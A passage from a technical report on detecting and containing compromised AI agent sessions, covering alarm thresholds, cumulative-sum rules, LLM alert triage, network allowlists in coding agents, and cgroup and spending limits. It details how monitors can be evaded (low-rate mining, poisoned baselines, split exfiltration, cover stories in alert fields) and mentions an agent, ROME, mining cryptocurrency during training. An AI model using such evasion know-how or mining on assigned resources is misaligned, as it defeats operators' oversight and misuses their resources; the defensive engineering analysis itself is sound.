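A detector that scores sessions needs a threshold, the score at which it alerts someone. A lower threshold catches more compromised sessions but also flags more normal ones. Because nearly all sessions are normal, even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, 10 of them compromised. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the best classifiers in the tests by Li and colleagues, had a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1.1%. At those rates it would flag 8.5 compromised sessions on an average day, along with about 110 of the 9,990 normal ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, would be about 7%.

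In general, if a share $\pi$ of sessions is compromised, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Perfect recall would raise the precision only to 8%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it, to 13%. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could flag no more than about one normal session in 1,200. The test set had 189 normal sessions, far too few to measure such a low rate. An operator would need about 3,500 normal sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

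When intrusions are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector seldom flags harmless events, a problem long known in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught both intrusions could flag only one in 100,000 harmless events. If it flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

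Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring such a detector. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he acknowledged that no experiments had tested this in computer security. He relied on studies of power stations, factories and ships, which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

A precision of 7% can still be useful. Reviewers who checked the 118 sessions flagged each day would find eight or nine compromised ones, compared with about one every eight days if they checked 118 random sessions a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 20 hours a day, which may be worthwhile if the agents handle customer records.

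Other detectors would be unusable at this scale. Zavrak cites a detector, built to catch attacks on agents, that had a false-positive rate of 66.7% on harmless data. It would raise more than 6,600 false alarms a day here.

A false-positive rate also means little without its unit. A rule that checks every minute of 10,000 eight-minute sessions a day makes 80,000 checks. If it were wrong in 1.1% of them, it would raise 880 false alarms a day.

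### Three alarm rules

Let $x(t)$ be a sandbox's average processor use in minute $t$, measured in cores. The simplest rule is a fixed limit $L$, with an alarm when

$$x(t)>L$$

As with the two-core miner described earlier, such a limit can miss a steady load and flag a short, healthy burst.

The second rule compares the reading with a rolling average. If $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the previous 30 minutes, the alarm goes off when

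$$x(t)>\mu(t)+3\sigma(t)$$

A threshold calculated from the running average and standard deviation of CPU use adapts to each sandbox, but mining also raises it. Suppose a sandbox normally uses a steady 0.13 CPU cores and a miner adds 2 more. The alarm would go off in the first three minutes of mining and then stop, because the miner's readings would have raised the average and the standard deviation.

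A healthy test run can prevent even that short alarm. If a test adds 4 cores for one minute, the limit rises to about 2.4 cores for the next half hour. A miner that starts ten minutes after the test raises the reading to only 2.13 cores, so it never triggers the alarm.

The third rule, a cumulative sum, adds up the excess over normal use:

$$S(t)=\max\bigl(0,\;S(t-1)+x(t)-m-k\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is normal use, $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm goes off when $S$ exceeds a limit $h$. The sum starts at zero, and quiet minutes lower it, but never below zero.

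The example below uses $m=0.13$ core, the average that Zheng and colleagues measured with Claude Haiku 4.5, with $k=0.5$ core and $h=5$ core-minutes. Each minute of mining adds $2.13-0.13-0.5=1.5$ to the sum.

| Minute | Reading with miner | Sum with miner | Reading with one-minute test | Sum with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 1.5 | 4.13 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 3.0 | 0.13 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 4.5 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
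| 4 | 2.13 | 6.0 (alarm) | 0.13 | 2.0 |

The miner triggers the alarm in minute 4, and the test never triggers it. A smaller miner takes longer to detect, triggering the alarm in minute 11 if it adds one core and in minute 51 if it adds 0.6 core. A miner that adds 0.5 core or less never triggers it.

This rule also produces false alarms. The same test would trigger an alarm if it ran for two minutes, or if the agent repeated it after less than four quiet minutes. Agents often repeat tests, but shell commands averaged only four to six seconds in Zheng and colleagues' measurements. A five-second command on four cores adds 0.33 core to the minute's average, which is within the allowance. Long builds would therefore cause most of the false alarms.

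### Choosing the allowance and the limit

Factories have long used cumulative sums to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The usual advice, as in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), is to set $k$ to half the increase that matters. An allowance of 0.5 core therefore suits a miner that adds one core. A smaller $k$ helps detect smaller miners but, according to the slides, makes the chart slower to react to large ones. Although the sum grows faster with a smaller $k$, $h$ must also be higher to keep false alarms equally rare.

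*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with $h=5$ that averages 465 readings between false alarms. The example measures everything in standard deviations and detects both rises and falls, so the figure doesn't apply to $h=5$ core-minutes, but it does show how false alarms add up across a fleet. A rule that detects only rises would go roughly twice as long between false alarms, or about 930 minutes at one reading a minute. At that rate, a hundred sandboxes running all day would still produce about 155 false alarms.

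Such figures normally assume that readings are independent and follow a bell curve. An agent's readings come in bursts, and one busy minute often follows another, so false alarms could be much more frequent than predicted. It would be safer to replay a few weeks of readings from a healthy agent and raise $h$ until the number of alarms is manageable.

Detection delay also matters. In *Application of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks*, Siris and Papagalou (2004) compared an adaptive threshold and a cumulative sum on detections, false alarms and the time taken to detect a flood of connection requests. A delay of a few minutes does little harm if the attacker is mining cryptocurrency. *CryptoGuard* (2025), a detector for Linux servers, takes about 85 seconds, which its developers consider reasonable for mining. But an attacker who needs only one second to send out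 a key file would finish before the adaptive threshold or the cumulative sum raised an alarm.

### Requiring two signals

Suppose the operator adds a second detector with the same recall and false-positive rate, and alerts someone only when both flag a session. If their errors are independent, the two rates multiply:

$$10\times0.85^2\approx7.2\ \text{real alarms},\qquad 9{,}990\times0.011^2\approx1.2\ \text{false alarms}$$

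Alerting only when both detectors flag a session raises precision from 7% to 86% but misses about one more compromised session a day. Alerting when either detector flags a session would catch 9.8 of the 10 compromised sessions but raise nearly 220 false alarms.

An agent's detectors may not be independent, because one tool call can trigger both. For example, installing a software package may download hundreds of megabytes and then compile them on several cores, so a traffic detector and a processor-use detector may both flag the same harmless installation. The table shows how precision changes if the number of real alarms stays at 7.2.

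| Chance that a session falsely flagged by one detector is also flagged by the other | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (independent) | 1.2 | 86% |
| 10% | 11 | 40% |
| 50% | 55 | 12% |
| 100% | 110 | 6% |

In the last row, the second detector makes precision slightly worse than using one alone, because it removes real alarms and no false ones.

Two alarms can go off together in healthy sessions even if the average correlation between their readings is low. Zheng and colleagues found that the correlation between processor and memory use ranged from −0.84 to +0.50 across tasks and averaged −0.39. But alarms depend on extreme readings, and a heavy test run can raise processor and memory use together even if they usually move in opposite directions. The operator therefore needs to count how often the two alarms coincide in healthy sessions.

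A rule that requires two signals works only if the attack produces both at the same time. Requiring both heavy processor use and heavy traffic would miss a cryptocurrency miner, which sends little data, and the theft of a key file, which needs little processing. A better pair for detecting mining is processor load while the agent is idle and a long-lasting connection.

The signals may arrive hours apart. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which let a defender wait after one signal instead of acting on every one. In the example above, one alarm would mean a 7% chance that the session is compromised, and a second independent alarm would raise that to 86%. Waiting is reasonable for a suspected miner but risky for a suspected theft, which may be over before a second signal arrives.

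Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a gradual way to combine signals. Each user, device or service has a risk score $r$, and a new signal of weight $w$ changes it to

$$r\leftarrow1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

Two signals of weight 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, above the alarm level of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours, so a second signal six hours after the first raises it to only 0.625, too low for an alarm. Rules that fire frequently carry less weight. In the version Canale recommends, a rule that fires ten times a day has half its original weight, and one that fires 110 times has a twelfth. The formula still treats signals as independent, so several signals from one harmless installation could add up to a high risk.

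### Starting from the number of alarms people can read

*From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of the economics of language models in security work, found reports ranging from a few hundred to well over 10,000 alerts a day. One of its sources gives about 100 for the median organisation and close to 1,000 for the largest, so the sources probably count alerts differently. The 118 daily alarms in the example would more than double the workload of a team at that median.

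An operator can instead set the threshold according to how many false alarms the team can handle. If the team can handle ten a day and there are 9,990 normal sessions a day, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.1%. Canale compared detection systems this way, using simulated company logs with 26 kinds of attack and about 415,000 events a day.

| Method | Attacks found within 10 false alarms a day | Attacks found at its own threshold | False alarms a day at its own threshold |
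|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, one event at a time | 0% | 73% | 4,640 |
| Tuned rules | 52% | 60% | 62 |
| Tuned rules with combined risk scores | 63% | 63% | 11 |
| The same, with risk spreading between linked users and devices | 71% | 71% | 19 |

The fixed patterns have the highest recall, but they perform worst when alarms are limited to the number staff can review in a working day (the alarm budget). The differences among the last three rows support combining signals, although the simulation favours this approach because every simulated system keeps complete logs. Canale also tested the methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the methods found the staged attacks within the alarm budget only once.

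The problem gets worse as a deployment grows. In the simulation, recall fell by half when the number of machines rose tenfold and false alarms were held at ten a day. A threshold that suits a pilot project with 100 sessions a day may therefore be far too low for a deployment with 10,000.

### What to compare a reading with

An alarm threshold depends on what the operator considers normal traffic, which varies by task. In Li and colleagues' collection, software sessions moved more than six times as much data as evidence sessions, so a single threshold would either flag legitimate software work or miss a 25 MB theft during an evidence task.

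It helps to compare a session with others that share its task type, agent and model, and then to compare each tool call with earlier uses of the same tool. The defender should group shell commands by what they do. The task type should come from the operator's request, because a monitor that inferred it from the session's behaviour could classify a mining session as a long build and find nothing unusual.

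Canale's simulation shows the benefit of comparing activity with a narrow baseline. None of the original methods detected the large thefts that appeared in only one log. A separate baseline for each account, database table and hour detected 29 of these 39 thefts.

Narrower groups also contain fewer sessions. If 10,000 sessions a day were split across 20 task types and five agents, each combination would average 100. The top 1% of a group that size would be a single session, so one unusual but harmless session could set the threshold for the day. Rare combinations might have no history. An operator could pool several weeks of data for them or fall back on a broader group.

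### Model updates and contaminated baselines

A model update can immediately make an old baseline wrong. Based on Zheng and colleagues' readings, an operator who set a half-core alarm using GLM-4.7-Flash and then switched to Claude Haiku 4.5 would get about 16 times as many false alarms per reading. After a few days, staff might raise the threshold too far or stop checking the alarms.

The operator usually knows when the model will change, so it can run the new model on a fixed set of tasks beforehand to prepare a new baseline. A simultaneous shift in every session may mean that the provider changed the model without notice, but a malicious package that all the sandboxes install could produce the same shift. Running the test tasks in a clean sandbox without that package would help distinguish the two causes.

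A baseline learned during an attack can hide the attack. If the two-core miner is already running when the operator measures normal use, $m$ becomes 2.13 instead of 0.13. Each minute of mining then adds −0.5 to the cumulative sum, which cannot go below zero, so it stays at zero. Axelsson warns that an attacker can also deliberately train a detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. A rolling average is vulnerable to this because the miner could start with a tenth of a core and use slightly more each day.

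Tuning has a similar weakness. Security teams often silence rules that keep going off on a particular machine, but a miner already running there could be what sets them off. Canale's tuned rules got their exceptions from a 12-hour trial period of harmless activity, and a real team can't be sure that its own trial period is harmless. The tuned rules also lost two-thirds of their recall on previously unseen kinds of attack.

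To limit the damage, the operator can learn the baseline from newly built sandboxes with known tasks, and use the median of many sandboxes instead of the mean. If one sandbox in ten has the miner, the mean rises from 0.13 to 0.33 core, but the median barely changes. A fixed upper limit is also a useful backstop, though it would miss small thefts.

### Theft below the threshold

A thief who stays within the allowance won't trigger a cumulative sum alarm, but the allowance limits how fast they can steal data. Suppose the operator counts bytes sent to each unfamiliar destination, with $m=0$, $k=10$ MB a day and $h=500$ MB. If the 5 GB database leaves at 167 MB a day, the sum grows by 157 MB a day and triggers an alarm on the fourth day, after 13% of the database has gone. To avoid the alarm completely, the thief would have to send no more than 10 MB a day, which would take 500 days.

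The thief could also split the data among ten destinations. Each would receive 16.7 MB a day, and the sum for each would reach only about 200 MB after 30 days, when the theft ended. A second sum covering all unfamiliar destinations together would detect this, but it would need a higher allowance because healthy agents keep visiting new sites.

None of this helps with the 2 KB key file, for which the alarm has to depend on the destination or the content.

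### Language models that sort alerts

A language model can read the records behind an alert and either close it or pass it to a person. Hugging Face used a model to sort security records when it found the intruder in July. Published tests show that models can remove most false alarms but often remove real ones too.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of model-based sorter on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded company activity that included a staged attack. Each sorter could search the surrounding logs. Of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack, the best sorter missed 40.4% and the worst missed 70.2%.

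One cause was that the sorters treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches returned no records, four of the five closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking a model to check its own decisions increased the number of errors. On review, one sorter corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, and another corrected 25 but changed 132.

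Tsegai and colleagues then built an alert sorter called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to a person. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, slightly more than the 18% that came from the attack.

The benchmark is easier than those figures make it look. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line filter that forwarded only the alerts from those two rules would have missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. This makes the failures of the five simpler sorters look worse, and AIDA's result weaker evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. None of the alerts involved a compromised AI agent.

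In Canale's simulation, which had more varied attacks, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it was given, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. At those rates, the 118 daily alarms in the earlier example would fall to 11 false alarms and five or six real ones. Precision would rise from 7% to about a third, but compromised sessions that nobody looked at would rise from 1.5 to at least four a day.

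An attacker can also influence the model that sorts alerts, because alerts often contain text the attacker chose, such as a filename or a command. Cover stories in those fields made the model close more attack alerts. Further training didn't solve the problem in Canale's tests. A small model closed 36% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types after ordinary training, and 43% to 86% after reinforcement learning.

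The arrangement that worked best limited what the model could decide. A fixed policy sent every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more directly to a person. The model could close other alerts only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. Over three simulated runs, the complete system kept 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. With only 25 cases, its true error rate could be as high as 13%. In three new runs, the model wrongly closed four attacks. The system detected only 17% of attacks of the kinds that Canale had left out of the tuning.

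An operator can measure these losses by staging harmless attacks, such as sending a decoy file to a server it owns, and counting how many of the resulting alerts reach a person. People should also review a random sample of the alerts that the model closes, though sampling alone would find missed attacks slowly. If the model closed 99 false alarms and three real alerts each day, someone who checked ten a day would find a real one about every three or four days.

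## Which quotas and network rules stop the damage early?

A limit stops some harmful activity immediately, while an alarm lets it continue until somebody reacts. A limit can also help detect that activity. If a sandbox may contact only four sites, an attempt to reach a fifth fails and leaves a record. Such an attempt has few innocent explanations if the task needs only those four. The firewall alerts during ROME's training came from network policy violations like this.

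A badly fitted limit produces many false alarms. If blocking outgoing traffic disrupted 2.2% of healthy sessions, the rate at which it disrupted known-good repairs in Amazon's test, an operator with 9,990 healthy sessions a day would get about 220 false alarms. It makes sense to start by recording what a limit would have refused, without enforcing it. After a few weeks, the operator can add the destinations that tasks need to the list of allowed destinations and begin to enforce it.

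### Allowlists, proxies and byte budgets

An allowlist is hard to enforce if programs can open their own connections. The usual solution is a firewall that drops all traffic leaving the sandbox except traffic to a proxy. Programs request sites by name through the proxy, which checks each request against the allowlist, logs it, and forwards or refuses it. If a program tries to connect directly, the firewall blocks and logs the attempt.

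An allowlist of network destinations can stop the theft of a 2 KB key file, which is too small to trigger an alarm on traffic volume. A list limited to weather services would have blocked the weather skill that sent its user's keys to webhook.site. An allowlist does not stop theft through a service it permits, so a long list protects less than a short one.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the preset allowlist of 71 domains for the cloud version of Codex. They include github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org, where anyone can open an account and receive files. OpenAI also lets an operator restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which fetch pages and information about them. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry a little data in the address it requests, as in the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT.

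A proxy can also count the bytes each session sends and stop forwarding at a limit. Traffic to the model's provider needs a separate, much larger limit because an agent may resend the whole conversation at every step. The production session that reached 670 KB of input at its 261st step would have uploaded about 88 MB to the provider by then if its input had grown evenly and the agent had resent all of it each time.

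If the budget for all other destinations were 20 MB per session, a thief copying the 5 GB database would lose the connection after 0.4% of it and would need 250 sessions to take everything. A daily budget across sessions would catch that slower attempt. The 20 MB figure is only an example, and an agent that publishes container images would need far more. The key file is small enough to fit in any budget, so this limit would not stop its theft.

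### Network rules in three coding agents

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, which is off by default according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. When a user turns it on, no domains are permitted at first, and in an ordinary session Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain. On Linux, the commands run in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections, and can reach the real network only through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each name against the list of permitted domains before looking it up, so a command can't hide stolen data in lookups of unlisted names.

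When the proxy refuses a connection, Claude Code names the host in the command's result. The model may then request to run the command again outside the sandbox. An administrator can switch off this retry and can make the allowlist strict, so that Claude Code refuses unlisted hosts without prompting anyone. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, but an administrator can make the program exit instead.

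An operator who wants to log or inspect all traffic from Claude Code's sandbox can replace the built-in proxy. The replacement also has to filter that traffic, because Claude Code's own domain lists no longer apply to it. The built-in proxy relies on the hostname that a program gives it and doesn't decrypt the connection. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the allowed list.

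Codex gives its commands no network access by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two switches, one that turns on network access and one that sends traffic through a filtering proxy. Turning on only the first gives commands unrestricted access. With both on, commands can't reach any outside destination until someone adds it to an allowlist, and a rule that denies a domain overrides one that allows it. Codex also checks whether an allowed name resolves to a private address, but OpenAI says this check can't fully prevent DNS-based attacks and recommends additional controls lower in the network where they are a concern.

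In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts run with full internet access and can read the operator's secrets. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from a hijacked agent, but a malicious package installed during setup could read them and send them out over the open connection.

Copilot cloud agent works on a repository in GitHub's computing service and submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal that other developers can review. Its firewall is on by default, with a recommended allowlist of package registries and similar sites. According to GitHub, when the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command responsible. Without the warning, a defender would need several logs to link the address to the command. However, the people who read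 the pull request may not be on the security team.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a user's computer | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default network access for shell commands | Unrestricted, because the sandbox is off | None | Recommended allowlist |
| Response to an unlisted site, with filtering on | Asks the user, or refuses under a strict list | Blocks it, and can request approval | Blocks it |
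| Record of a refusal | Host named in the command's result | Exported log event, if the operator turns on export | Warning on the pull request |
| Examples of traffic outside these rules | Web-fetching tool, MCP servers | Web search, which has its own setting | MCP servers, setup steps |

The last row shows a serious weakness. The malicious imitation of Postmark's mail tool was an MCP server, so Claude Code's command sandbox and Copilot's firewall would not have covered it. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code program in a container or virtual machine, which puts everything behind one boundary. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends isolated machines that can reach only approved addresses.

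An allowlist also loses its value if every project can extend it. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that an organisation's administrators can stop individual repositories from adding entries. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have comparable locks.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes the network policy OpenAI applies to its own use of Codex. The policy permits expected sites, blocks a few such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. When a security tool reports something odd on an employee's computer, a language model reads the Codex logs, including which requests the proxy allowed or refused, and helps the security team decide whether it was normal behaviour, an honest mistake or an incident. OpenAI doesn't report how many refusals fell into each group, which another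 operator would need to know to judge how suspicious a refusal is.

### Keeping real keys out of the sandbox

Network rules can't recover a stolen key, so it helps if the sandbox never holds a usable one. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real key, so a malicious script that sends the placeholder to its author leaks nothing useful. When a command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.

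The operator has to list every file and variable to protect. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic, a feature Anthropic still calls experimental. The operator should specify which hosts may receive each key, because otherwise the proxy inserts the key in requests to any host on the allowlist. The protection covers only commands in the sandbox. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks a protected file instead of showing a placeholder, so tools that need the file stop working.

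### Processor, memory and process limits

Linux cgroups can limit a group of processes as well as measure it. The operator writes a value to a control file, and the limit applies to every process in the group and any processes they start. The kernel's *Control Group v2* documentation describes four relevant files.

| File | At the limit | Record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| cpu.max | The kernel makes the group wait for its next share of processor time | Count of throttled periods | A miner that runs below the cap for weeks |
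| memory.high | The kernel slows the group and tries to reclaim memory | Count of times the group exceeded the limit | A miner that needs little memory |
| memory.max | The kernel kills processes if it can't reclaim enough | Count of kills | The same miner |
| pids.max | Attempts to start another process or thread fail | Count of failures | A miner that needs only a few threads |

Setting cpu.max to "200000 100000" allows 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds, which equals two full cores. This limit protects other users of the machine, but a two-core miner could run under it forever. The cap in pids.max mainly stops a program that keeps copying itself.

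Unlike memory.max, memory.high never makes the kernel kill a process. This gives monitoring software time to decide what to do, though usage can exceed the limit in extreme conditions. A memory.high of 1 GB would badly slow a Monero miner that uses the full 2.2 GB table, but a miner in light mode would fit within it. Neither limit counts reserved large pages by default, so those need a separate limit.

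Monitoring software can watch these counters and react as soon as one changes. The operator must keep the control files inaccessible from inside the sandbox, since an intruder who can write to them can raise the limits.

### Limits on containers, graphics processors and spending

Limiting each container's resources doesn't help if an intruder can start a hundred containers. Kubernetes can also set a quota for a whole namespace, a section of the system that one team or project uses. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* explains that a request over the quota fails with an error that identifies the limit. A burst of these errors is worth investigating if the account normally starts only a few sandboxes, although two training runs starting together could also cause a burst.

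The same quotas can cover graphics processors (GPUs). In an example from Kubernetes, containers in one namespace can request no more than four GPUs in total. This would stop an intruder from claiming more, but it would not have stopped ROME's mining, which ran on GPUs already assigned to its training. A time limit on each job would at least have ended the mining when the job's time ran out.

Most coding agents need no GPU, so the operator can block access to the GPU's device file with a small program attached to the agent's cgroup. Any attempt to open the file is unusual. Linux can also limit the GPU memory a cgroup uses, but many legitimate GPU tasks fill the card's memory, so this limit does little to restrain a miner.

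Cloud providers limit how many machines an account can run, often with separate limits for each region and type of machine. These quotas cap the bill if a thief obtains a cloud key. An operator that uses only two regions can ask for a quota of zero GPUs everywhere else, so that a refused request there is a strong sign of compromise. The quotas don't limit what the thief runs on machines the account already has.

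A spending cap on a model key limits LLMjacking. At $1 per million tokens, a thief who uses 2 billion tokens a day would reach a $200 cap in about two and a half hours. The operator's own agent uses the same key, so it would stop too. A thief who takes $2 worth of tokens a day would never reach the cap. One in a hundred of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected cost more than $178, so a key that serves several sessions a day would need a higher cap to avoid sometimes cutting off legitimate work. Some billing systems update late, so spending can pass the cap before it takes effect.

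### A processor budget for each session

A budget on total processor time catches the miner that stays within the cpu.max limit. The following totals for a healthy session are based on the average use and run time that Zheng and colleagues measured.

$$0.132\times348\ \text{s}\approx46\ \text{core-seconds (Haiku)},\qquad 0.076\times648\ \text{s}\approx49\ \text{core-seconds (GLM)}$$

A budget of 1,000 core-seconds therefore allows about 20 times the average. Cgroups have no setting to limit total processor time, but they keep a running total in microseconds. A small program outside the sandbox can read this total every few seconds and act when the total reaches one billion.

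| Activity | Average load | Time to use 1,000 core-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Software build on four cores | 4 cores | 4 minutes |
| Agent with a two-core miner | 2.13 cores | 8 minutes |
| Agent with a half-core miner | 0.63 core | 26 minutes |
| Agent with a miner on a tenth of a core | 0.23 core | 72 minutes |
| Agent alone, working continuously with Haiku | 0.13 core | 2 hours 6 minutes |

A budget is the cumulative sum used for alarms, but without subtracting normal use or an allowance, so the total never falls. Even the smallest miner eventually reaches the limit, whereas an alarm with an allowance of half a core would never go off for a miner that uses less than that.

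The budget would also interrupt legitimate work, including a four-core build after about four minutes, long test suites, data processing, machine-learning experiments on the CPU, and any session that keeps an agent busy for more than about two hours. Nobody can tell from the averages how many sessions it would interrupt, because a few heavy ones may use hundreds of times as much CPU time as the rest. The operator could set the budget by task type, with perhaps 50,000 core-seconds for compiling a browser, and let a person extend it.

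An intruder who can start new sessions gets a new budget with each one. If 100 sessions a day each used their full 1,000 core-seconds, together they would use the equivalent of slightly more than one core running all day. That is a small loss, but 10,000 sessions would use about 116 cores, so a large operator also needs a daily budget for each user or project.

### Why fixed memory limits work badly for agents

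Zheng and colleagues argue that a single memory limit for a whole container suits agents poorly. A hard limit set at peak demand would waste more than 90% of the reserved memory, since demand peaks less than 2% of the time. A limit set at average demand would make the kernel kill normal test runs. A limit that works at first can also fail later, because repeated tests may not release all their memory.

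Killing an agent also wastes more time and work than restarting a web server. In the tests, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of task time, and killing the agent destroyed its conversation so far. A new attempt may take a different route and not reach the same solution. Whether the conversation is lost depends on the set-up, though. In Amazon's training service, the agent's own program runs outside the sandbox, so killing the sandbox would lose files and running processes but not the conversation.

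AgentCgroup instead proposes a controller of the same name that gives each shell command its own cgroup inside the agent's. A small wrapper creates the group when the command starts, records its peak memory and duration, and removes the group when it ends. The agent can declare that a command will need a lot of memory or only a little, and the wrapper sets memory.high accordingly. If a command still fails for lack of memory, the wrapper adds a message to the output with the command's peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller.

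If memory runs short, AgentCgroup first delays the command's requests for more memory, with longer delays for low-priority work. If that isn't enough, it freezes the command's processes. They stop running but stay in memory, so the agent is delayed without losing its work. The code that imposes the delays runs inside the kernel because a burst of one or two seconds may end before an ordinary monitoring program reacts.

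The team tested the controller by replaying the memory use of three recorded sessions at 50 times normal speed. At their combined peak, the sessions needed about 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. Without the controller, the kernel killed one of the three processes, which the paper reports as 66% survival. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. In a milder test with 1,300 MB, the controller cut the high-priority process's 95th-percentile wait for memory by 29%.

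The difference between 66% and 100% is therefore a single process. The experiment also replayed recordings, which can't respond to a message or choose a smaller test, so it didn't test the exchange between agent and controller. It used a kernel with patches that Linux had not yet accepted. AgentCgroup is designed to share memory fairly, and none of the sessions was malicious. A compromised agent could declare a high need for every command, so a defender would still have to set a firm upper limit for the session.

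Separate groups for each command would nevertheless help with detection. A Git command is unlikely to need 2 GB, whereas a test run might. The kernel also reports whether a group still contains running processes. Any that remain after the command ends could be a miner started by an installation script, or a database or web server that the agent needs for its next test.

### What to do when a limit trips

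Five responses are available, and it makes sense to begin with the ones that are easy to undo.

| Response | What it stops | Cost if the session is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle the processor | Most of a miner's income | Slower work |
| Cut the network | Further uploads and contact with an attacker | Failed downloads, and failed model calls if the agent runs inside the sandbox |
| Freeze the processes and save evidence | All computation in the sandbox | A wait, and connections that time out |
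| Revoke keys | Use of stolen keys anywhere | New keys for every session that shared them |
| Terminate | Whatever is left in the sandbox | Lost work |

Reducing a suspected miner's CPU cap to a tenth of one core takes away 95% of its processor time if it was using two cores. A legitimate build mistaken for a miner would slow down just as much, but a person can restore its speed by changing one value. Cutting the network comes before freezing the process because the kernel may still send data that the process handed over before it stopped. The freeze should follow quickly, since a malicious program that loses its connection may start deleting its traces.

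Freezing can take a moment, and the kernel reports when it has finished. An investigator can then copy the memory, the list of processes and connections, and any files on a RAM disk. Terminating the sandbox would destroy all of this. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack depended on logs that had survived on a sandbox. Frozen processes still take up memory, so an operator can't leave hundreds of sandboxes frozen for long.

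An operator who suspects that keys have been stolen should act in a different order, cutting the network and revoking the keys at once, then freezing the sandbox. Throttling is pointless because the key file takes less than a millisecond to send, and freezing the sandbox doesn't stop a thief from using the keys on another machine. If each agent has its own keys, revoking one agent's keys doesn't interrupt the others.

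Linux can kill every process in a cgroup with one command, including processes that are just starting. Killing only the miner could leave behind a program that restarts it. A job that the agent scheduled on the host, outside its cgroup, would survive and has to be found separately.

How much of the response to automate depends on how often the alarm is right. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 118 of 10,000 sessions a day, about 110 of them healthy. Automatically terminating every flagged session could waste about $1,070 a day in model charges, at the average session cost that Zhu and colleagues found, and lose the unfinished work. Throttling them would mostly just delay them. If two independent detectors had to agree, only about one healthy session a day would trigger a response, and an automatic freeze would be easy to justify. An attempt to send a decoy key anywhere is even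 stronger evidence, and waiting for a person to respond would give the thief time to use anything else that had already been sent out.

An attacker can also exploit automatic responses. If hundreds of agents read the same poisoned page and try to contact a blocked site, freezing them all automatically would halt the whole operation. The operator could cap automatic freezes at, say, 20 an hour and call a person after that. In a real mass attack, this cap would leave some compromised sessions running, so the system should still cut their network access while it waits for that person to respond.
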